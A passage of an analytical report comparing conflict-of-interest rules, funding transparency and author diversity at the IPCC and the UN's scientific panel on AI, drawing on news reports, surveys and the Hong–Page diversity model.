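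The committee also considered ties to governments. One co-chair was representing her government at the UN climate talks. The committee decided that she had no conflict of interest, but advised her not to negotiate on topics she dealt with at the IPCC. It also recommended that senior IPCC leaders sit apart from their national delegations when governments approve reports.

### Oil company employees as authors

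Campaigners have objected to oil company employees on IPCC author teams for years. The ETC Group (2017), an environmental organisation, reported that 108 civil society groups had asked the IPCC to reconsider the author team for its report on 1.5°C of warming. The team included employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco. For AR6, an Aramco employee was one of two coordinating lead authors of a chapter, and a Chevron employee was a review editor for the chapter on energy systems. Truthout's *IPCC reports analysis of fossil fuel industry excluded from policymakers brief* quotes Julia Steinberger, an AR6 lead author, who considered such roles an untenable conflict of interest even though the authors had disclosed their employers.

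The dispute returned during the AR7 selection, when Saudi Arabia proposed Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese economist who has worked for Aramco for almost two decades. Critics called the proposal "political capture", Mathiesen (2025) reported that June in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*. A Saudi spokesperson replied that the country worked constructively to ensure the IPCC's reports reflected rigorous science. The IPCC appointed Babiker as a coordinating lead author in August, according to Mathiesen (2025) in *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*. According to illuminem's summary of that article, his chapter covers the role of corporations in global warming.

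In September 2026, the French newspaper *L'Humanité*, the *Guardian* and three other European outlets published an investigation into eleven Working Group III researchers with ties to Saudi Arabia or Aramco. Five had links to KAPSARC, a research centre that the Saudi state funds and the energy minister chairs. Agracia (2026) reports the IPCC's reply in *11 investigadores del IPCC, señalados por sus vínculos con Arabia Saudita*, a Spanish blog's version of a French news report. The IPCC said that it had identified no conflicts, that a professional affiliation is not a conflict in itself, and that the situations in question could be resolved.

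Whether the IPCC is right depends on which part of its policy is applied. Under one paragraph, a conflict exists where a person could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. An Aramco economist's salary is unlikely to depend on one chapter, so there may be no conflict under this definition. But the policy also covers any interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity, and circumstances that would make a reasonable person doubt that objectivity count as a potential conflict. Working for the world's largest oil company while running a chapter on what corporations do to the climate surely meets this broader test.

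The IPCC also didn't say in its reply how it resolved the situations. Recusal can work for a lead author who writes one section among many, but it works badly for a coordinating lead author, who shares responsibility for the whole chapter. If the IPCC found some other safeguard, publishing it would have answered much of the criticism.

There is still a reasonable case for including some of these authors. People who study how oil-exporting economies could cope with falling demand often work in those countries, where many institutions depend on the state or its oil company. Under the policy, conflict rules should not damage geographical balance. Banning everyone with ties to a national oil company would make the Gulf states harder to represent, and the report might be less informed about how they would respond to climate policy. The case is stronger for including such experts as lead authors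 than for putting them in charge of a chapter about companies like their employer.

### Disclosure at the UN

The conflict rules for the UN AI Panel consist of one paragraph in resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly required candidates, as part of their nomination, to disclose "all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence. Members must keep their disclosures up to date. This disclosure requirement is broader than the IPCC's, under which authors report only interests that are significant and relevant. But the Assembly did not decide what should happen after a member discloses a conflict.

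| Step | IPCC authors | UN AI Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| When they disclose | Before appointment, then every year | At nomination, then on an ongoing basis |
| Who reviews the disclosure | Working Group Bureau, with review by a committee | Not specified |
| How to deal with a conflict | Giving up the interest, or recusal | Not specified |
| What becomes public | Unresolved conflicts that the committee tolerates | Not specified |

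The panel could fill these gaps itself, because it writes its own rules of procedure. As of early December 2026, however, it does not appear to have published those rules, any recusal rules or its members' declarations. The panel's FAQ relies on members' duty to disclose and on their serving in a personal capacity. The panel may have internal rules, but readers of its reports cannot tell whether anyone follows them.

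### Members from companies

The four members Oweke counts are easy to identify from the membership list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral of France leads research on AI and healthcare at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Nickel of Germany is a research director at Meta. Silvio Savarese of Italy is a professor at Stanford and chief scientist at Salesforce, a business software company.

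Nickel and Tadesse work for different companies, so the cap on shared affiliations does not affect them. Both have knowledge the panel needs and could easily have qualified on expertise alone. Nickel works on the alignment of advanced AI, meaning how to make it act as people intend, and Tadesse develops AI projects with governments and charities in Africa.

The European Union has a stricter rule for its own scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). Under this rule, the UN panel would have lost all four company employees and Román Orús of Spain, who co-founded the company Multiverse Computing. It could also have lost Vukosi Marivate of South Africa, a co-founder of the start-up Lelapa AI, and Leslie Teo, the former GIC economist, who leads the development of a language model at Singapore's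 national AI programme. These losses would have reduced the panel's range of disciplines and its African membership.

A conflict can also arise when the panel assesses a company that employs none of its members. Its first thematic brief was about OpenAI's agents, and none of the 40 members lists OpenAI as an employer. But Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in it, so harsh findings could help Google and Meta or hurt Microsoft. This does not mean that Barral, Nickel or Tadesse let such interests affect their work, or even that they worked on the brief. A published recusal rule would have let readers see how the panel handled these possible conflicts.

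Members' employers are public, but the members page doesn't list shareholdings, consulting fees or research grants, so a professor with a large grant from an AI company would look more independent than Barral or Nickel. Published declarations would probably reveal more about the panel's academics than about its company employees, whose main interest is already known.

Other interests are professional. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on making AI safe. Under the IPCC's distinction, the belief that advanced AI is dangerous would be a bias for other members to balance. Leading an organisation that raises money because of that danger is an interest to declare, though not necessarily a conflict.

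### The member from Sberbank

Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned and develops AI models. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine objected to him. Published accounts of the objection, such as Digital Watch Observatory's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, mention a potential conflict of interest but do not identify it.

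Neznamov's job creates two possible conflicts. His employer sells products that use AI, as Microsoft and Google do, and is controlled by a government at war with Ukraine. The commercial tie should be treated like those of the other company employees. Ties to the state are harder to judge, because other members have them too. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, for example, and Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency. Excluding everyone with an official role would remove people who know how governments use and regulate AI, and in some countries it would leave few senior researchers to choose from.

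Ukraine may have had more specific information, but the Assembly had no procedure for examining it. If Neznamov had been a candidate for the IPCC Bureau, a committee would have reviewed his form before the election and could have ruled him ineligible. At the UN, he presumably disclosed his position at Sberbank, but nobody has published how the reviewers assessed it, so his appointment doesn't show whether they considered Ukraine's concern.

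### Who pays for the panel

The General Assembly gave the AI panel no new budget, and UN staff support it with existing resources. The resolution invites governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The preliminary report names four funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay's founder set up.

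Naming donors is not enough to judge their influence. The panel can risk offending a donor that provides 5% of its money, but one that provides 80% could halt much of the work by leaving. As Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, the report does not give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind.

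In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) added the allegation that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline alone does not establish much, because the UN may have acknowledged only that members have interests to declare. That would be routine, since the resolution requires them to declare their interests. The headline does not state that the UN acknowledged any influence of those interests on a report, which would be far more serious.

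Ties of this kind are also hard to interpret. A researcher whose donor owns shares in an AI company might hesitate to criticise it. But some donors fund research on the dangers of AI because they fear what the companies are building, and their grants could make a researcher more critical. If declarations listed each member's main funders, readers could consider both possibilities. Until then, the allegation justifies asking for such declarations, but it is poor evidence that the panel's findings are biased.

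### The case for publishing more

Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published their critique on 8 July 2026, soon after the preliminary report came out. They complained that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust, but did not claim that companies or governments had captured it. The article disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and its publisher disclosed receiving money from the Omidyar Network. Readers of the critique therefore learned more about the critics' interests than the panel's readers learn about its members' interests.

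Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommended the European Medicines Agency's approach because the UN's AI panel itself warns about the concentration of power in AI.

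They proposed that the panel publish how it reaches conclusions, document its deliberations and show where members disagree. To address conflicts of interest, they wanted full declarations from every member, details of all funding, and a standing committee with rules on recusal. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, and a firm separation between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat but also has its own policies to promote.

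Tucker and colleagues assigned the measures on conflicts and funding to governments and the UN Secretariat, but the panel could act on conflicts without waiting for either. Its members could agree to publish their declarations, and nothing in the resolution prevents the panel from adopting recusal rules. Pooled funding depends on donors and is riskier. Oweke describes shrinking contributions to the UN, and a government that cannot choose what its money supports may give less.

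By October, little seems to have changed. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main concerns.

### Confidentiality and company scientists

Full publication has drawbacks that the critique omits. The IPCC's form covers the interests of authors' siblings, adult children and close colleagues, so publishing it in full would disclose information about people who did not apply for a post. Experts who have angered a government or a powerful company might also fear that opponents would search their declarations for material to use against them. The UN does not pay its panel members, so some good candidates could reasonably decide that a seat is not worth the exposure.

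Supporters of confidentiality also argue that people disclose more when only a reviewer will read the form. The IPCC's experience gives this argument little support, because many candidates left their forms almost blank even though they knew the forms were confidential. Publication might not have made them more candid, but outsiders who knew about an undisclosed consultancy could have pointed it out.

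As a compromise, the panel could publish members' employers, grants, consulting work and shareholdings, naming each company, and share exact amounts and information about relatives only with a confidential reviewer. It could also list every recusal. With only 40 members, this would take far less work than at the IPCC. The reviewer should come from outside the panel, because members who have to write a report together every year will be reluctant to question each other's finances.

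Removing company scientists would still leave the panel dependent on AI developers for much of its evidence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the preliminary report relies heavily on evidence from developers, such as scores on tests of their own models, and a panel of only professors would have to use much of the same evidence. Someone who has run such tests inside a company may be better at spotting a misleading one. The resolution also allows the panel to consult company scientists without giving them seats. But a company can choose whom it sends to a consultation and what they reveal, while a member has to defend the report among colleagues for three years.

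Recusal would keep some of that knowledge while limiting the members' influence, but it is harder for a small panel than for the IPCC. If Barral stayed out of the passages on medicine, Bilal Mateen, a physician who leads AI work at the health organisation PATH, could still cover them. But if all four company employees stayed out of work on the most advanced models, the panel would lose most of its inside knowledge of one of its central subjects. A more practical rule would let them explain technical points and correct errors, but leave the drafting and final judgement about their employers and rival companies to other members.

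## Counting who was chosen

The IPCC appointed 664 experts from 111 countries to write and edit AR7. Women make up 46% of them, according to the IPCC, and 51% come from developing countries and economies in transition. The UN AI Panel has 19 women and 21 men, of 37 nationalities. Both bodies look well balanced by gender. They also look geographically balanced when people are counted by citizenship, but less so when they are counted by workplace.

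### AR7 compared with AR6

The IPCC chose 721 experts for AR6, of whom 33% were women and 44% came from developing countries and economies in transition. The table shows how each share changed from AR6 to AR7, using the head counts in the three working groups' reports.

| Share of experts | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and economies in transition | 42% → 46% | 44% → 56% | 48% → 51% | 44% → 51% |
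| Women | 27% → 43% | 41% → 52% | 31% → 41% | 33% → 46% |
| First time as author or review editor | 62% → 61% | 53% → 65% | 45% → 60% | 53% → 62% |

Newcomers are a majority in every working group because most nominees were new. Only Working Group III also chose new nominees at a slightly higher rate than others, 20% compared with 17%.

Most of the geographical change came from Africa and South America in Working Group II. The IPCC counts 44 Africans in the group, up from 25, and 31 South Americans, up from 17. Over the same period the number from Asia fell from 42 to 32, which the combined figure for developing countries does not show. Asia now supplies 13% of the experts assessing the impacts of climate change, although about half of the world's people live there.

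Working Group I changed much less. It had 25 African experts in AR6 and has 22 in AR7, about 11% of the group both times, according to the IPCC. Climate modelling needs expensive computers and large research teams, which may be why this group has the smallest share from developing countries.

### The trend since 1990

Carbon Brief, a climate news website, has counted IPCC authors back to the first assessment report, which about 100 people wrote. Only 8% of them were women, with none in Working Group I, and only 10% worked at institutions in the Global South (Tandon, 2025, *IPCC’s special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*).

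Women's share then grew slowly, to 21% in AR5 (McSweeney, 2018, *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*). It rose by 12 percentage points in AR6 and another 13 in AR7, a larger gain in two assessments than in the previous four. The share at Southern institutions reached 38% in AR6 but only 42% in AR7. Selectors can find more women among working scientists, but a country with few climate institutes may need decades to build them.

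The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026) gives women's share in AR6 as 44%, which would make the latest gain only two percentage points. This is almost certainly a mistake, because 44% is the AR6 figure for developing countries and economies in transition.

Women have been less common in the more senior roles. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) found that, in most reports since the fourth assessment, women made up a smaller share of coordinating lead authors than of lead authors. In the sixth assessment, Working Group I's review editors had the highest proportion of men, with 31 men and six women.

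The Global South's share has grown mainly as North America's has shrunk. Almost 30% of the first report's authors came from the United States, compared with about 10% in AR6 and 8% in AR7. Even so, Southern institutions account for only 31% of the contributions since 1990 that Carbon Brief has counted, while 84% of the world's people live in the Global South.

### Why the counts differ

The IPCC lists each AR7 author's country of citizenship and country of work. Carbon Brief compared the two in Tandon (2025), *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*. Half of the authors are citizens of countries in the global South, but only 280 (42%) work in one. The IPCC counts 111 countries among the authors and Carbon Brief counts 90, probably because they use different measures.

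British institutions have the most AR7 authors, with 59, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Only five of the 13 authors at Saudi institutions are Saudi citizens. Nine of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship work outside India.

Comparing North and South misses experts who move from one Southern country to another. Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese economist at the Saudi oil company Aramco, counts as Southern whether the count uses nationality or the employer's country, but a job there does not give someone knowledge of daily conditions in Sudan.

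Africa's total seems to fall the most when authors are counted by workplace. The IPCC's regional figures imply about 104 African authors, while Tandon finds around 70 who work on the continent. Ten of them are at the University of Cape Town.

The figures also depend on how countries are grouped. Carbon Brief defines the North as Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, so it counts South Korea and Israel in the South and Ukraine in the North. The IPCC groups economies in transition, several of which are in Europe, with developing countries. The IPCC's 51% and Carbon Brief's 50% by citizenship are therefore close partly by chance.

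Some experts can choose which country to apply through. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship, lives and works in Paris. Tandon reports that the French focal point warned her that competition among its applicants would be "extremely tough" and advised her to apply through Algeria, which she did with French support. She became an AR6 lead author, and the IPCC lists her citizenship as Algerian. Saheb worked outside academia and had few journal articles, so this route may have brought in expertise that the usual one would have missed, though it did not add anyone who worked in Algeria.

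The date of a count can also change the result. The IPCC reported that Working Group III had 226 experts for AR6 at selection, 48% of them from developing countries and economies in transition. A later IPCC page lists 278 experts for the same report, with 41% from those countries. The two pages may not count the same roles, but teams do change. Debra Roberts, who co-chaired Working Group II for AR6, told Carbon Brief that authors with the fewest resources became noticeably less involved as the cycle went on. The AR7 figures cover people who accepted a post in 2025, and some of them may leave before the end.

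The IPCC is now discussing whether to select experts by citizenship or by residence. In September 2025, 114 people attended an expert meeting in Geneva on gender, diversity, equity and inclusivity. The meeting's draft recommendations, which not every participant supported, encourage the Bureau to evaluate which basis serves diversity better and to write guidelines on dual citizenship. The IPCC document also warns that some of its trust fund's money may be going to institutions in the Global North, presumably because citizens of countries in the Global South who work there can qualify for travel support.

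### The UN AI Panel by nationality and workplace

The same test can be applied to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which publishes its members' nationalities and short biographies. This recount treats members as working where their current main job is, and having founded an organisation somewhere does not count as a job there. A case is unclear if the biography gives no location for the job, or lists jobs in different regions without showing which is the main one. The regions follow Carbon Brief's division, with Türkiye in Asia and Russia in Europe.

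| Region | Members by nationality | Members who clearly work there |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia, except Japan | 11 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| Europe | 12 | 11 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 9 |
| Japan and Australia | 2 | 2 |
| Unclear | 0 | 6 |

By nationality, 23 of the 40 members (58%) are from the Global South. Only 12 clearly work there, or 18 (45%) if every unclear case is counted as Southern. The panel therefore has a larger Southern share than the AR7 authors by nationality, but at best a slightly larger one by workplace.

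Two members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are US nationals, but at least seven work in the United States. The other five are Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, Hoda Heidari of Iran, Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Silvio Savarese of Italy. The nationality cap limited Americans to two seats but did not limit how many members could work for American institutions.

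Three of the unclear cases could raise the American total to ten. Maria Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines and is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. The biographies of Maximilian Nickel, at Meta, and Bilal Mateen, at PATH, do not give a location. The other three unclear cases are Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde, who runs the company CoastGIS, Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico and Haitao Song of China. Coello Coello and Song probably work in their own countries, which would bring the Southern total to 14.

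Dieng and Korolova are at Princeton, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are professors at ETH Zurich. Each university has therefore reached the limit of two members per affiliation. Two members clearly work in Latin America and the Caribbean, the same number as at Princeton.

A count by nationality can hide where members work, most plainly for the eight African members. Dieng, El-Assady, Tegawendé Bissyandé and Rita Orji work in Europe or North America, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, works in Kenya. Only Vukosi Marivate in South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda clearly work in their own countries. Four of the eight come from countries that the UN classes as least developed (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda), but of these four, only Nakatumba Nabende works in one.

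The recount measures where members work, which is only a rough guide to what they know. Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, and may well know more about AI research there than many people who live in the country.

### Which fields the panel covers

The UN sorts the backgrounds of the AI panel's members into three groups (core technical expertise, applied AI and infrastructure, and policy and ethics) but does not publish how many members belong to each. Sorting the biographies by main field gives 29 members in core computer science and AI, seven in applied fields, and four in social science, law or ethics.

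The applied group consists of Mateen and Joëlle Barral, who work in health; the physicists Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Román Orús; Dieng, who works on AI in the natural sciences; and Dramé and Tadesse. The four in the last group are Ressa; the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online; and Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance.

Some members could be counted in a different field. Heidari and Korolova hold posts in computer science but also study AI's effects on society, and Leslie Teo is a former economist. Kumar and Lior Rokach apply machine learning to other fields, and Song's biography lists no discipline. Moving Heidari, Korolova and Teo to social science and Kumar and Rokach to applied fields would still leave 24 of the 40 in core computer science.

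Many of these computer scientists study people as well as machines. Four of them, Juho Kim, Orji, Ottley and El-Assady, work on how people interact with computers, which is as many as work in social science, law and ethics combined. They can probably judge research on whether users trust a chatbot. Judging a claim that AI will lower wages takes different training, and the panel relies largely on Teo for economics.

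Law, education and political science also seem thinly represented, since no biography describes an academic post in any of them. Livingstone is the only specialist on children, so if she is busy or mistaken, the panel has nobody else to check that part of a report. These gaps come from giving nearly three quarters of the seats to one discipline, not from geographical balance, since specialists in the missing fields could have come from any region. The concentration does help the panel follow a technical subject that changes quickly.

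The IPCC's summary figures for AR7 don't include experts' disciplines. The Geneva meeting recommended including more schools of economic thought and fields such as anthropology, which suggests that some participants saw a gap in the range of disciplines too.

### Which countries supply authors

Differences between countries begin long before selection. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted 4,394 authors by country across the first four assessments. About three quarters came from Europe and North America, and 45% of countries had never had an author. None of those countries was in Annex I, the UN climate convention's list of industrialised countries.

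They then used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how several factors relate to an outcome, and found that national income per person, population, use of English and levels of higher education were all associated with the number of authors a country had. Among countries outside Annex I, English-speaking ones had 2.5 times the participation of the others. This association may partly reflect other things, such as old ties to British universities, but a language effect is plausible because authors have to write and argue in English.

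African countries had more authors than their income, population and education would predict, possibly because the IPCC's concern for regional balance was already helping African candidates. Asian and South American countries had fewer than predicted. The small island nations of Oceania were the most under-represented, and the UN AI Panel also has no member from a Pacific island state.

Ho-Lem and colleagues thought that part of the gap reflected differences in scientific capacity, which would change slowly. Their data end in 2007, and the IPCC's teams have become much more mixed since then. Selectors can make teams more mixed before capacity changes, but one way is to choose citizens of Southern countries who already work in the North.

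### Where the authors trained

Authors who work in the South may have trained in the North. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera and colleagues, 2016) used CVs to trace where the people who wrote AR5's volume on cutting emissions had studied and worked, and with whom they had published. Institutions in the United States and Britain dominated their training, although the authors formally came from a more varied set of countries.

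A small number of authors also wrote papers together regularly. Corbera's *Who writes international climate change reports?* found that, of the 20 who did so most often, 85% had worked on an earlier assessment and half had worked on at least three. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central to the group, and scholars from the humanities were almost absent. The study concluded that broader geographical participation may widen the range of viewpoints less than people had assumed.

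That conclusion is reasonable but goes a little beyond the data. Two economists with doctorates from the same American department may share methods and still disagree about what rich countries owe poor ones, and a CV does not show such disagreements. The study also covers only one working group, in an assessment more than a decade old. It does establish that experts' nationalities can be much more varied than their education.

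The UN AI Panel may follow the same pattern. Only five of the 40 biographies name the university that awarded the member's doctorate, and all five universities are American or British. Kim studied at MIT, for example, and Coello Coello at Tulane. This is weak evidence, because five is a small share and people are more likely to mention a famous foreign university than a local one.

### What nationality measures

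Nationality is a good measure of a formal link to a country. Selectors can check it from a passport, and a candidate cannot easily change it to win a seat, although people with two passports have some choice. Nationals often speak the country's language, have family and professional contacts there, and understand how its institutions work. Governments care about nationality too, as Brazil and Poland showed when they praised their nationals on the UN AI Panel.

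Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report. They draw on governments' comments on the AR6 summary about cutting emissions. If they are right, the tie that makes a government more willing to accept a report may also let it influence the text.

Nationality is a poor measure of how well someone knows daily conditions in a country. A Senegalese expert who left at 18 counts the same as one who runs a laboratory in Dakar, but the second is more likely to know how often the power fails and which official data to distrust. This knowledge helps an expert judge, for example, whether a clinic can use a diagnostic tool.

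Residence would be a better measure of this knowledge, but it also has problems. A foreign consultant two years into a posting would count as local, while a scientist who had fled the country would not. Experts who live abroad may also be freer to criticise their home government. If the UN had required half of its panel to work in the Global South, it would have had to replace some members who now work at Princeton or ETH Zurich, possibly with people who had less access to the most advanced research.

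Selectors could ask candidates where they have worked during the past ten years and on which countries' problems, rather than relying on citizenship or workplace alone. The answers would distinguish a professor in Luxembourg who spends every summer at a laboratory in Ouagadougou from one who has not been back in decades. The IPCC already publishes each author's citizenship and workplace, which allowed Carbon Brief to compare them. The UN publishes each panel member's nationality and a short biography, so finding out where all 40 work requires looking some of them up elsewhere.

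## What balance does to the work

Critics of balance rules think the rules lower the quality of a report by giving places to people who would not have been chosen on expertise alone. Supporters reply that a mixed group writes a better report, and that governments are more likely to accept it. It would be very hard to test these claims directly, by having two panels write the same assessment and grading the results. Most of the evidence comes from computer models, surveys of authors and the reception of finished reports.

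### A model in which variety beats ability

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known theoretical argument for mixed groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, simple programs called agents look for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent has three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the point one place ahead, then four, then eleven, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of the three checks finds one. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends when no agent can improve on the current point.

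Hong and Page ranked every possible agent by its average result when working alone. They then compared groups of top scorers with random groups over 50 trials.

| Group size and highest number allowed | Average result of the top scorers | Average result of the random group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, numbers up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 agents, numbers up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 agents, numbers up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

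Hong and Page argue that the top scorers were too alike. Agents that do well alone tend to use similar numbers, so they get stuck in the same places and cannot help each other.

However, the agents differed very little in ability. In one run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so any agent chosen at random was nearly as good as the best. None resembled an unqualified applicant, so the result applies, at most, to choosing among people who have already met a high standard.

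Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group from a big enough pool will beat an equally large group of the pool's top performers, given four assumptions. The theorem assumes that agents never make a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution alone, that for every solution except the best, some agent can improve it, and that a single agent outperforms all the others.

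In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrated the proof with six agents and a die that picks among them. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six agents, who together always find the best solution. Keeping the fifty best performers from 10,000 rolls produces fifty copies of the same agent, which are no better than one, so the theorem compares a whole team with one of its members.

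Hong and Page had acknowledged that the identical copies come from the simplified version of the theorem they published, and wrote that in a more general version the top performers are only similar. But Thompson is right that the published theorem is no guide to hiring, because real applicant pools don't contain thousands of identical people.

Thompson's case against the experiment is weaker. She reran it and got the same result, but argued that diversity was not the cause. Groups she built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

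This may only show that Hong and Page measured diversity badly. They compared agents' numbers position by position, so an agent with 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one with 9, 5 and 6, even though both get stuck at the same points. In the run Thompson printed, three of the ten best agents used 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and two used 4, 12 and 13. The ten best used only ten different numbers between them, while her sample random group used 19.

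A group stops only at a point higher than every other point its numbers lead to, so with ten numbers it stops at the highest of 11 points, and with 19 at the highest of 20. The highest of 11 random values between 0 and 100 averages about 92, and the highest of 20 averages about 95. That gap is roughly the size Hong and Page found. A group could get the maximum diversity score with only ten numbers, which might explain why Thompson's most "diverse" groups did worse than expected. The experiment is still decent evidence that the best individual performers can duplicate one another.

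### From agents to experts

An expert panel differs from this model in almost every important way. The model's agents share one goal and recognise an improvement at once. A panel's authors argue about what would improve a chapter, and nobody can look up the right answer. Hong and Page also left communication and learning out of the model, and they warned that groups whose members differ in identity often have more conflict and less trust.

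Hong and Page's result is about differences in how people approach a problem, which may not match differences in nationality or gender. A Kenyan and a Norwegian hydrologist might complement each other well, but the model cannot show whether they would. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing different concepts of diversity can lead to unjustified conclusions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when.

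The task probably matters too. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical problems. In estimates, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the true cost of a policy is 100. Two excellent economists from the same school might both estimate 94, while two weaker ones from different schools estimate 88 and 110. The second pair's average, 99, is much closer. Averaging doesn't help a team find a flaw in a climate model's code, and one person who understands the code may be more useful than ten who don't.

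IPCC authors and UN AI Panel members weigh uncertain estimates and also work on technical points, so the research doesn't favor either side of the argument in every case. It suggests taking more risks for variety in chapters that weigh uncertain estimates, and fewer in those that depend on a technical point.

There is some direct testimony that balance lowers the standard of individual appointments. *Participant Diversity*, Standring's chapter on how the IPCC selects authors, quotes an insider who said that joining the process could help people "even if people don't start out with the highest scientific qualifications". On this view, a selector accepts a thinner publication record now in the hope that the person will become a stronger scientist. The chapter suffers if it needed the stronger record, but a chapter team can often support one less experienced member without the text getting worse.

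### Who shapes the chapters

Balance can improve a report only if the people it brings in affect what the report contains. For *Climate for women in climate science*, Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018) asked women who had written for the IPCC about their influence and received more than 100 responses. Many reported good treatment and influence, while others thought that some women were poorly heard. The obstacles women faced varied with race, nationality, command of English and discipline.

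The Indian newspaper The Hindu reported that 87% of the women in the study had a positive experience, but 60% said that a few scientists controlled the discussions and writing. Both can be true, since an author may enjoy the work and have a say in her own section while two or three colleagues decide the chapter's main message. The study did not include men, so it could not show whether they felt equally shut out.

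A larger survey also included men. In January 2019, the IPCC (2019) sent questions to 1,520 authors, review editors and support staff from its fifth and sixth assessment cycles, and 533 replied. Among both men and women, 44% agreed that a few scientists controlled what was written. This suggests that concentrated control is a general feature of author teams rather than something only women face. However, women were more critical than men on other questions.

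| Statement | Women who disagreed | Men who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute to the chapter | 18% | 11% |
| The discussions included all points of view | 23% | 9% |
| Women and men had an equal opportunity to shape the reports' content | 25% | 9% |
| People from developing countries could contribute fully | 30% | 20% |

Eighty percent of respondents described their experience of shaping their own chapter as good or excellent, but only 51% said the same about shaping the report as a whole.

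The makeup of the sample limits how far these numbers can be trusted. About half of the women replied but only 28% of the men, so the combined figures give women's views more weight than their share of the people surveyed. Only 9% of respondents, about 48 people, came from Africa, while 65% came from Europe and the Americas. The answers about developing-country authors therefore came largely from their colleagues, who can mistake silence in a meeting for contentment.

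### Time, money and English

Lack of time was the only obstacle that most respondents (55%) said had limited their own participation. A third mentioned childcare, and 31% mentioned a lack of financial support from their country. Respondents saw more obstacles for their colleagues than for themselves, with 64% citing weak writing skills and 41% citing command of English as barriers for colleagues. The IPCC pointed out that many people can observe and report the same incident, so these figures probably overstate how many authors struggled.

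Language can affect the evidence a report assesses as well as the discussion. In a survey of the people who wrote AR6's volume on physical science, *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), only 20% of responses indicated that the chapter had assessed literature in languages other than English. People who worked on regional chapters were more likely to report it. This is some evidence that local experts change a report's content, at least where the subject is local. It is weaker evidence that balance changes content in general, because a chapter on cloud physics may lose little by using only English sources.

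Coordinating lead authors strongly influence whether newcomers can contribute. One survey respondent wrote that scientists from developing countries depend heavily on how open these leaders are, and another praised a coordinating lead author who was "deliberately and effectively inclusive". *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* reports that diversity among senior authors has lagged behind diversity in the teams.

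Coordinating lead authors, who head each chapter, can do less without a chapter scientist to manage references and coordinate contributions. They often have to find outside money to pay for one. CLARE, a research programme on climate adaptation, funds chapter scientists because leaders from the Global South often can't get this money. Two coordinating lead authors may look balanced as a pair even though one has a paid assistant and the other answers thousands of review comments after teaching all day.

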